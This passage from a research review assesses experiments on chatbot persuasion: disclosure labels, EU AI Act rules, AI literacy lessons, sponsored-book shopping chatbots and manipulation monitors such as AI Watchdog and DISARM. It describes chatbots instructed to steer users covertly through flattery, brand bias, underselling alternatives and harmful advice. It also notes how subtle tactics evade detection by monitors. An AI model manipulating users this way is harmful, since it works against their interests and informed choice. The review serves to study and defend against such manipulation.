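| AI label on a written message (Gallegos and colleagues) | Who wrote it | None detected |
| AI label on a chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Almost nothing new | Practically none |
| Pop-up on a targeted advert (Carrella and colleagues) | The style suits their personality | Very small |
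| General warning before a chat (Orchinik and Rand) | AI may have orders to persuade, and may give only one side | Shift smaller by two or three points |
| Intent disclosure before a chat (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Which view this chatbot has orders to promote, and how | Shift smaller by about seven points |

This fits persuasion knowledge theory fairly well. The two notices that worked gave people a reason to suspect they weren't getting the whole story, while the others described the author or the style. The comparison is loose because the experiments also differ in format and in how they measured persuasion. Only Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a label with a statement of intent in the same experiment. Their disclosure combined the goal, the method and the instruction to conceal it, so we don't know which part caused the effect.

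In an earlier study, however, Costello and colleagues told believers in conspiracy theories that an AI would try to change their minds, and the AI remained about as persuasive as it was without the warning. Perhaps the AI gave the believers specific evidence against a factual claim, and they found it convincing even knowing that it was trying to persuade them. When a policy is contested, there is usually a decent case on the other side, so people have good reason to discount an argument they know is one-sided. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

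### Reminded people and protected people

Both successful notices appeared immediately before the conversation, and the intent disclosure stayed on screen during it, so both worked as cues. Neither team retested people a week later with a different chatbot and no notice. The older research can't fill this gap, because Wood and Quinn included only warnings given within 15 minutes of the argument.

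Repetition could weaken the effect. Each participant in the new experiments saw a notice once, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day might see it a thousand times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people may get used to a disclosure, and busy people give little attention to familiar security messages, as phishing shows.

Participants who read that a chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion may also have been reluctant to admit that it succeeded, and so may have reported less change than they felt. The donation question in the American housing experiment partly guards against this, but it was only one of five questions in the measure. An experiment that recorded what warned participants later bought, signed or voted for would be more convincing.

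The biggest uncertainty is whether the notices made people more discerning or just harder to persuade. Automated fact-checking rated 95.7% of the British chatbot's claims as accurate, so the intent disclosure halved the effect of mostly true information. Discounting that information may have been wise, since true claims can still make a misleading case, but people may equally have dismissed some good arguments.

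Neither team tested whether the same notice would make people learn less from an honest, balanced chatbot. The small change in general trust is mildly reassuring, but people can trust AI in general and still discount a particular chatbot's sound advice.

People in the British experiment also had to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, so it can't show how often a warning would make someone leave. In ordinary life, someone who reads that a chatbot has been instructed to change their mind might close the chat, which would protect them more than any counterargument.

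### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the aims are to reduce risks such as impersonation, deception and manipulation at scale, and to help people decide how far to trust what they read.

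For chatbots, the required notice covers only the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party, and that notice had no effect in the British experiment. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect it to protect people much against persuasion by an obvious chatbot. It may still matter where people would otherwise take an AI for a human, such as on the phone or on social media. People also have an interest in knowing what they are talking to, even if the knowledge doesn't change their opinions.

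The Act exempts interactions that are obviously with an AI. The Commission reads this exemption narrowly, partly to protect children and others who may be less likely to notice, so chatbots for the general public will normally have to carry the label even if 98% of users don't need it. The Commission considers one prominent notice enough in most cases and warns that too many can cause "banner blindness", but it expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as health and financial advice or AI companions. Political persuasion isn't among its examples, and a reminder that the chatbot is an AI would only repeat information that made no difference.

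The guidelines come closest to requiring disclosure of intent for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating. These agents must reveal whom they act for. Someone who learns that an agent works for an insurance company can guess much about its purpose, though not its exact instructions. A chatbot labelled in compliance with Article 50 may still break other rules, including those on misleading consumers.

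Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from a different EU law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. It requires political adverts to carry a label and name their sponsor, and advertisers who use personal data to target people must explain how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would add a chatbot's purpose and instructions to the AI label, and make the disclosure binding and open to audit. Honest campaigns may not welcome this, because people who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, even though the chatbot had mostly told the truth.

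A dishonest campaign could lie about its chatbot's instructions or disclose nothing. Someone who relies on disclosures might then trust a chatbot with no disclosure more than one with an honest disclosure. A general warning like Orchinik and Rand's avoids this problem because a school, a browser or a public body can give it without knowing any particular chatbot's instructions. But it would appear before honest conversations as well as manipulative ones, and users would have to work out which kind they were in.

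## AI literacy lessons

AI literacy lessons try to explain why chatbots argue so fluently and make mistakes so confidently. A warning that a chatbot may have been instructed to persuade people doesn't explain either. The lessons' designers hope that people who know how a language model works will rely on it when it deserves trust and resist it otherwise. Three recent trials have tested such lessons, but only one used chatbots that were trying to persuade people.

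### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute online tutorial in which the player takes the role of a language model in training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a text, so the player picks the next word from a list. In the second, fine-tuning, the player answers questions by imitating examples of good answers. In the third, the model learns from human feedback, and the player chooses which of two acceptable answers people would prefer. Wrong choices in the early stages raise the player's "loss", the measure of error that real training is meant to reduce. Short notes explain ideas such as why models make things up.

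The LLMimic tutorial also teaches people about persuasion. Players see examples of manipulative language, produce messages about losing weight that appeal to logic and credibility, and learn how a model can use emotion and personal details to influence someone. This makes the tutorial partly a prebunking lesson, so the trial can't show whether knowing how models work would be enough by itself.

Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to play LLMimic or watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots running GPT-4o. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second, adapted from a test OpenAI uses to measure manipulation, tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". Nobody paid real money, but the researchers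 asked people to act as if they would. The researchers counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay any amount or chose a promoted hotel.

| Chatbot | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Request for money without a cause | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| Hotel booking | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
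| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

After adjusting for the type of chatbot and people's backgrounds, the researchers estimated that the lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99, *p* = .045). Odds are the number of people persuaded for every person who isn't. If a chatbot would normally persuade half of its users, the odds are 1 to 1. The lesson would lower them to 0.58 to 1, so the chatbot would persuade about 37% of users, or about 13 fewer people in every 100.

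The true effect could be much smaller, because the interval almost reaches 1, which would mean no effect. The raw difference of 11 percentage points also shrinks to about 9 after adjusting for a chance imbalance between the groups. More LLMimic players got the request without a cause, which persuaded few people in either group. Another analysis of the same data gave a *p*-value of .053, and the result for each individual chatbot could be due to chance.

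The conversation followed soon after the lesson, and both groups had just answered a quiz question about how language models persuade people. The trial therefore didn't test whether the benefit lasts without such a cue.

### Discernment or general resistance

The lesson also seems to have made people less likely to give to charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may lead people to resist good and bad requests alike, but they also see signs that people were telling the two apart.

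Among people who agreed to pay anything, LLMimic players offered more than video watchers to the charity ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). Including people who agreed to pay nothing, the charity would have received about $50 per LLMimic player and $47 per video watcher, while the other chatbot would have received about $11 and $20 respectively. We would expect this pattern if the lesson had taught discernment, but only 11 people in each group agreed to pay the chatbot without a cause, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

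The researchers also point out that LLMimic players rated the hotel chatbot higher for "truthfulness" and "social responsibility". These labels are misleading because the truthfulness question asked whether people felt they had enough information to decide, and the social responsibility question asked about their attitude to AI persuasion in general. An automated analysis classed 23% of the hotel chatbot's sentences as biased information, compared with 9% for the chatbot that asked for money without a cause. Feeling well informed by the hotel chatbot therefore isn't clearly a sign of good judgement.

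It is also unclear why the lesson worked. LLMimic players rated their own AI literacy higher than people who had watched the video did (an average of 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4), but people with higher ratings were no less likely to be persuaded. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so it doesn't explain the effect either. Perhaps the material on persuasion caused most of the effect, as the one-paragraph warning did in Orchinik and Rand's study. Comparing LLMimic with a version that leaves out that material would help test this.

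### A short text about ChatGPT

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a simpler lesson on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text explaining that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, what its limitations are and how to use it well. The text included screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction to ChatGPT.

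The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Half of the solutions were wrong in ways a careful reader could detect. Pupils could accept ChatGPT's answer or choose from four others. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means ignoring correct advice.

| | Read the full text | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
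| Followed correct advice | 63.2% | 80.9% |

Across both groups, pupils followed wrong advice 52.1% of the time. The full text had no statistically significant effect on this rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 percentage points less over-reliance to 13 points more. The paper's title is too definite, because a trial this small could have missed a large benefit.

Pupils who had read the full text ignored correct advice much more often, and this result is clearer (*p* = .025). The gap between how often pupils followed correct and wrong advice was 25 points after the introduction but only 14 after the full text, so the lesson may have made them less discerning. Puppart and Aru doubt that the pupils had simply become averse to ChatGPT, because they would then have rejected more of its wrong answers too. But the pupils did reject slightly more wrong answers, so general scepticism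 remains plausible.

Pupils who took longer to decide followed less of the wrong advice but also less of the correct advice, so taking more time didn't clearly help them tell good advice from bad.

Even when pupils rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes is of limited use to someone who can't solve the puzzle, which fits Willingham's argument that people need to know a subject to think critically about it.

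Short texts may still help. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI.

### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail, then discussed faulty answers together. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked a further question if necessary.

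Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. The teachers hadn't used these problems in the workshop, and nobody told the pupils that some prompts were poor.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
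| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for good prompts could be due to chance, which suggests the pupils hadn't just become suspicious of every prompt. Their judgements of the chatbot's answers also tracked the quality of the prompts more closely. However, pupils scored 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it on *d′*, a combined measure of how well they told good prompts from poor ones, and that difference could also be due to chance.

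The school's timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop. The final comparison was between 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who hadn't. The two groups held similar views about AI beforehand, but the researchers didn't measure their ability in science. Their analysis also didn't account for pupils being in the same classes, so one unusually strong class or good science teacher could explain part of the result. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which Clerc and colleagues attributed to end-of-year scheduling.

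The large difference in follow-up questions is still encouraging, because nobody reminded pupils to ask them. But the habit may help less against a persuasive chatbot, which can use its reply to make its case again.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people ranked items in a survival exercise and then discussed their rankings with an AI. The AI tended to repeat their mistakes. Training in how to write prompts reduced this and improved the AI's advice, but some errors still got through. Such training could help people whose assistant agrees with them too readily, but it probably wouldn't help much when a company has told the chatbot which product to recommend.

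### Why a wrong answer differs from a persuasive one

The three trials differ in so many ways that their results don't really conflict.

| Trial | Practice | Delay before the test | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Playing a model in training and producing persuasive messages | Minutes | Agreeing to a request or choosing a promoted hotel |
| Puppart and Aru | None | Minutes | Following correct and wrong answers |
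| Clerc and colleagues | Judging answers and revising prompts | Two days | Accepting prompts, judging answers and asking further questions |

The two lessons with practice had better results than the text, which fits the evidence from general critical-thinking courses. But those lessons were also longer, and each trial measured a different outcome, so we can't attribute the better results to practice alone.

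The most important difference here is between relying too much on a chatbot and being persuaded by one. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot how long they can stay in a country without a visa, and it gives the wrong number of days. If they accept the answer, they have relied on the chatbot too much, and they could have caught the mistake by checking the government's website. Now suppose a visa agency's chatbot tries to sell the traveller the agency's help by accurately reporting how many applications fail, how long an appeal takes and how much a missed flight costs. Checking those figures wouldn't show the traveller that they don't need the help.

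A lesson on why language models make mistakes would prepare the traveller for the first case. In the second case, they need to ask who wrote the chatbot's instructions and what the chatbot has left out. Knowing that a model predicts the next word doesn't answer either question. LLMimic's third stage is more useful here, because it shows players that people choose which answers a model learns to give.

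Over-reliance can also be severe when nobody is trying to persuade. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study by Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi on visual details from films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose a model that usually got these questions wrong. When people could ask it for advice, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and average confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16%. Most AI advice is much better than this, so the figures don't describe ordinary use, but they show how readily people accept answers they have little reason to trust.

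### Feeling literate

Literacy lessons might also make people overconfident. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes the researcher Robin Welsch saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the underlying evidence is weaker than his statement suggests.

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more, but this accounted for only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.21). Two other kinds of self-rated AI literacy, critical appraisal and practical use, had no clear relationship with overestimation.

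Nobody in this study took an AI literacy lesson, so it can't show that such lessons cause overconfidence. People who think highly of their abilities may rate themselves highly on both AI knowledge and logic. In a second experiment, which offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment, people overestimated their scores about as much without ChatGPT (by 3.9 points on average) as with it (3.8).

The study is more useful as a warning against judging a course by asking pupils whether they now understand AI better, because their answers would show very little about whether the lesson had protected them. Self-rated literacy didn't predict scores on the logic questions, and Fan and colleagues found that it didn't predict resistance to persuasion. The French pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking weren't reliably related to what they did or how well they scored.

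### Practising with an AI's help

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people could learn to judge information by practising with a good chatbot. Sixty-seven people took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each, they judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

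The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items participants discussed with it. But accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because participants missed more fakes. One participant wrote of the chatbot's fact-checking, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive".

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* suggests that regular chatbot use may weaken people's own ability to detect misinformation, but its evidence is limited because no group did the same tasks without AI. People may have done worse because they were bored, or tired by the end of each session. Their accuracy at the start of a session, which Rani and colleagues consider a cleaner measure of learning, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −15.3 to 1.7).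 The safest conclusion is that the chatbot helped people with the items they discussed but didn't teach them a lasting skill.

Better evidence of harm comes from another subject, maths. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students did 48% better while using ChatGPT, but then did 17% worse in exams than students in a comparison group.

The chatbot's style may also matter. In the news study, people did better on their own after the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, and tended to do worse after it had given the answer immediately. These are correlations from a small sample, and the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so some patterns will be coincidences. People who were already good at spotting fakes may also have prompted the chatbot to ask different questions.

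### Learning from an AI's failures

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes letting students experience AI failures firsthand. Students begin by trusting the AI, then discover in a fairly safe setting that it has misled or flattered them. They gradually learn when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask a human expert. For example, they might accept an AI's birthday poem without much checking but take a contract clause to a lawyer. Komissarov compares the unpleasant discovery to the weakened dose in an inoculation and argues that instruction alone can't replace it.

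Komissarov describes this hypothesis as untested for AI and supports it with informal observations from teaching. Part of the reasoning is also doubtful. It relies on the frustration of being fooled to supply the threat in McGuire's theory, but Banas and Rains's results didn't support that part of the theory.

Another risk is that students may become too distrustful of AI. In the Estonian trial, pupils who saw screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes went on to reject more of its correct answers, and being fooled in person might have an even stronger effect. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also show what language models do well. A course based on failures could do this by including tasks where the AI is right and telling students when they doubted it unnecessarily.

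Which AI failures a lesson covers would matter too. Showing students an invented citation teaches them to check citations. To prepare them for a persuasive chatbot, a teacher could have them read a convincing case built entirely from true statements, decide what they think, and only then see the facts it left out.

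## Chatbots that steer consumer choices

A shopping chatbot may sway buyers who have no strong preference just by making one product sound better than the others, without changing their minds about a contested subject. Two experiments from 2026 measured both whether people noticed this steering and what they chose. In both, the groups that noticed the steering most weren't the ones that resisted it most.

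### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one title from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A computer randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each person to be sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

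About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books at the top, and the other four used a chatbot. The neutral chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book in the same plain way. The persuasive chatbot had instructions to push people towards the sponsored book. The labelled chatbot had the same instructions, but people read beforehand that it would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. The covert chatbot had to persuade people without making them suspicious.

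Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books it favoured. For each person, they calculated the share of the named books that were sponsored, counting it as zero if the person reported no bias. The last column of the table gives the average.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy in naming sponsored books |
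|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Covert chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not clearly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The researchers tested chatbots running on five leading models and found no significant differences between them.

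Most people didn't notice the persuasion. Those who noticed bias in the persuasive chatbot named the books it favored with 80% accuracy. The covert chatbot was less effective, but it still beat the neutral one by 14 points, and people weren't clearly more likely to notice bias in it.

### What the "Sponsored" label did

The label and warning nearly doubled the share of people who noticed bias, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 points. That fall could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, corrected for multiple comparisons).

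Labels may still help despite this result. The rate was about 34 points higher with the persuasive chatbot than with the neutral one, and the best estimate is that the label removed a sixth of that increase. But the interval includes a reduction of nearly half, which is about what a statement of the chatbot's instructions achieved in the British political experiment. Salvi and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a difference of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They also tested the persuasive chatbot without the label in January 2026 and with it in February, so people weren't randomly assigned between the two versions.

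It is also unclear how many people in the labelled group knew about the promotion, because the researchers asked whether people had noticed "any bias". Someone who saw a chatbot openly promote a labelled book might not call that bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments.

Ignoring the label wasn't necessarily a mistake either. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the others, and a reader could see the label and still reasonably want the book. The experiment shows how far a chatbot can redirect demand, but not that people ended up with worse books, although they might if publishers of weak books paid for the promotion.

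### Underselling the alternatives

People could see from the label which book the chatbot was promoting, but not how it was treating the others. Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to classify the chatbots' descriptions. The persuasive chatbot almost always praised the sponsored book more warmly and wrote an average of 67 more words about it. It also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, giving little reason to read them.

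People were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the other books in these two ways. Extra praise didn't predict their choices, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained it. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign the tactics that the models used in each conversation. Outright false praise was rare.

Underselling is hard to notice for the same reason as the missing facts about the bus lane. A shopper who sees a dull description of a book can't tell that the chatbot could have written a better one. A lesson about flattery or false urgency wouldn't help much, but reading the publishers' descriptions of two or three alternatives might.

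### Second thoughts

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created real interest in the books it promoted, because people would otherwise have given them up more readily.

Another reading is that most people didn't care much about the choice. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet more than 60% of each group preferred a dollar to a book. People who don't mind which book they get are easy to steer, but they may be harder to steer when choosing a laptop or a pension.

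The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let people choose between the book and the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3 points with the neutral chatbot, and by an insignificant 1 point with the search page. The drop was larger as a share of the people who had first kept their book. In the group with the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, 26 of these roughly 152 people, or about one in six, now took the money.

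The labelled group reacted almost as strongly, although its members had been told about the promotion from the start. Either they hadn't taken in the label, or they disliked hearing that they had been in an experiment on manipulation.

### Noticing and following anyway

In an earlier experiment, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 shopping assistant steer people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*). About 61% noticed the steering. The researchers randomly varied which product the assistant favoured, and estimated that favouring the other product would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The effect was weaker among people who had noticed the steering, but still significant.

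Noticing the steering may therefore give some protection, though the people who noticed may also have differed in other ways. It didn't give full protection. A shopper may see that an assistant favours one bag and still find its reasons convincing, or have no better reason to choose the other.

People can also find a manipulative assistant helpful. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 76% to 87% of people who talked to an AI with a hidden agenda called it helpful. The paper takes this as a sign that they were largely unaware of the manipulation, but an assistant can steer people on one point and still give them some good advice.

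### A watchdog in the conversation

*AI Watchdog* reports the most direct test so far of whether prebunking helps people in a live conversation with a manipulative chatbot. The study also tested just-in-time warnings, which appear alongside suspect messages during the conversation. The researchers randomly divided 150 Americans into five groups of 30. Each participant planned a week in Paris with a chatbot running GPT-4o, then used it to research a work presentation about social media.

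In each task, the chatbot used five dark patterns, which are moves that steer people against their own interests:

- **Sycophancy:** it complimented the user's taste before making a suggestion.
- **Brand bias:** it described one option much more warmly than another.
- **Anthropomorphism:** it claimed human memories or sensations, such as remembering the smell of bread.
- **Sneaking:** it brought in a topic the user hadn't raised as if it followed naturally.
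- **Harmful advice:** it encouraged the user to disregard a risk, for instance by putting clients' names in the presentation.

After each of these, the user had to choose between options. One choice, for example, was between two hotels. The chatbot called one "a boutique gem" and described the other in a single plain sentence, although the favoured hotel cost more and had lower ratings on Google. The researchers counted how often people chose the option the chatbot favoured. People could also flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

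Two groups received prebunking. One read a briefing that defined the five patterns, and the other also wrote a manipulative message, much as players of *Bad News* do. Two other groups had no briefing but saw an animated dog beside the chat. When a separate AI model detected a dark pattern, the dog barked, named the suspected pattern and asked a question to make the user think again. One of these groups could dismiss the warning. The other had to type a reply before continuing, a design technique called cognitive forcing. The fifth group received no help.

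| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer | Reduction compared with no help, in points (95% interval) | Dark patterns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | – | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 11.7 (2 to 21) | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 12.4 (2 to 23) | 10.7% |
| Warnings people could dismiss | 53.7% | 18.0 (8 to 28) | 4.3% |
| Warnings requiring a reply | 63.0% | 8.7 (−1 to 18) | 0.7% |

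In the researchers' own analysis, only the dismissable warnings differed significantly from no help (*p* = .004 after correction for multiple comparisons). The researchers had predicted that warnings requiring a reply would work best, because having to stop and respond has reduced people's reliance on AI in some one-off decisions.

### What 30 people per group can show

The best estimate is that prebunking reduced steering by about 12 points, two-thirds as much as the dismissable warnings did. The researchers' figures therefore don't support their conclusion that prebunking may help people recognise manipulation without helping them resist it, or their statement that prebunked people followed the chatbot at "control levels".

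The intervals in the table show how uncertain this is. They come from each group's standard deviation, which was 16.6 points with no help and 19.5 after the briefing. The standard error of the difference between those two groups is

√(16.6²/30 + 19.5²/30) ≈ 4.7 points

and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of 11.7. These intervals leave out zero for both prebunking groups, but they make no allowance for the number of comparisons. The researchers' stricter test did, and gave *p* = .073 for each prebunking group. That is inconclusive, which is different from showing that prebunking failed.

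When the two prebunking groups are combined, the reduction is 12 points, with an interval of about 4 to 20. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, but it suggests that prebunking is more likely to have some benefit than none.

The experiment doesn't show that just-in-time warnings work better than prebunking either. The dismissable warnings beat the briefing by 6.3 points, with a standard error of 5.2, so the true difference could easily be zero. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 160 people per group. We also can't tell whether requiring a reply made the warnings less effective.

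Even if the briefing's benefit were confirmed, it would be near transfer, because people encountered the same five patterns minutes after reading about them, in a study that had told them to expect manipulation.

The measure of resistance also has problems. No group received the same suggestions without the dark patterns, so the 71.7% doesn't show how much the manipulation added. Some suggestions were probably fine. People accepted 77% of the suggestions that followed a compliment, but turning down a good museum just because the chatbot had been flattering wouldn't help them. The warned groups may therefore have become more discerning or just less agreeable. The researchers included choices after neutral messages, which could have helped to settle this, but reported results only for the steered choices.

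The hotel choice is a better test because the favoured hotel was worse by ordinary standards. Half of the people with no help chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw warnings they could dismiss. This result comes from one choice out of ten, with only 30 people per group, but it is the clearest sign that the warnings improved decisions.

### Flags and fake headlines

Four in five people flagged no dark pattern. The prebunked groups flagged the most, and the group that resisted best flagged only slightly more than the group that got no help. The differences between the groups could be due to chance.

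However, flagging is a weak measure of recognition, because it took an extra click and brought no reward. People who had just seen the dog bark at a message also had little reason to report it again. After the tasks, people rated how present dark patterns had been. The group with dismissable warnings averaged 3.1 out of 7, against 3.5 for the group with no help. This is more surprising, since the dog had repeatedly warned them about dark patterns, but a group of 30 is too small to rule out a modest increase in awareness.

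All participants also took a test of how well they could tell true headlines from fake ones. People with higher scores flagged slightly more dark patterns (a correlation of 0.19) but weren't clearly less likely to follow the chatbot (−0.07). If this holds up, the skill that most prebunking studies measure barely predicts whether someone will resist a chatbot. But 150 people are too few to show that the two correlations really differ in strength.

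People who reported more trust in AI followed the chatbot somewhat more often (0.22) and reported less manipulation (−0.33). Participants answered these questions and took the headline test after the conversations. A bad experience with the chatbot could have lowered their trust, so these results can't show that trusting people are easier to steer.

### How a warning could change a choice without raising awareness

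The researchers hypothesize that a dismissible warning works through quick, intuitive thinking, but that writing a reply uses up the attention people need to examine the chatbot's message. They didn't measure attention or effort.

A simpler possibility is that the warning, which arrives just before the choice, makes people pause long enough to compare the hotels' ratings. They could then choose the better hotel without thinking about manipulation, and have nothing to report when asked about it later. Another is that people treat the warning as a second opinion. If one adviser recommends a hotel and another objects, choosing the other hotel is reasonable even for someone who doesn't understand the objection.

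Written replies may have had less effect because people had to write so many. The monitor raised about 13 alerts per person over 28 messages, so people in that group had to stop and type a reply almost every other turn. The researchers set no minimum length, so a tired participant could type one word. Requiring a single reply before an expensive purchase might work much better.

### Warnings that reveal the chatbot's plan

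A larger experiment found that warnings during a conversation can help people both recognise manipulation and resist it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice while it secretly pursued a harmful goal, such as nudging someone with a question about money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, it tagged each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden goal it might serve.

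Without DISARM, people moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With it, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. People with DISARM also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5, compared with 5.0). They were also less willing to act on the advice, but this difference was smaller.

Of all the messages that DISARM users sent, including those before the first warning, 40.5% showed no resistance, and fewer than one in twenty challenged the chatbot's motives. People more often argued with its reasoning or explained why the advice didn't suit them. Those who argued with the content tended to be persuaded less, while challenging the chatbot's motives was not reliably linked to which way people moved. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that users can resist well without challenging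 the chatbot's motives.

DISARM's warnings relied on information that no ordinary user would have. The chatbot planned each tactic before writing, and the interface displayed that plan as a warning. When Smith and colleagues had an AI model try to detect the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. The human judges agreed only moderately with each other.

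The monitor in *AI Watchdog* did much better, matching the script for about 80% of messages, probably because the manipulation was so blunt. One sign of brand bias it looked for was a reply with several sentences about one option and only one about the other. The covert chatbot in the book experiment had instructions to keep its descriptions about equally long, which would remove that sign.

### False alarms and dependence

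For people who could dismiss the warnings, the monitor flagged about 87% of the planned dark patterns, but also about 23% of the messages meant to be neutral. Roughly a third of all its alerts were on these neutral messages. Human judges found dark patterns in only 2% of the messages meant to be neutral, so few of these alerts had caught an unplanned dark pattern.

The proportion of wrong alerts would be much higher with a mostly honest chatbot. Suppose only one message in 28 is manipulative. At the same rates, the monitor would usually catch it but would also raise about six false alarms, so roughly seven in eight alerts would be wrong. People who heeded every warning would turn down a lot of good advice, and others would learn to ignore the warnings. Neither experiment included an honest chatbot, so we don't know how people would respond to false alarms on sound advice.

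People also have to trust the monitor itself. The researchers who built the dog point out that it acts as a second layer of persuasion, and that a company with the wrong incentives could use it to steer people. It has to read every message to work, including those about illness or debt. Their prototype sent conversations to a server, but they argue that future versions should run on the user's device.

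Smith and colleagues worry that a warning system could become a "protective honeypot", making people feel safe continuing a conversation they should leave. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show how many would have left.

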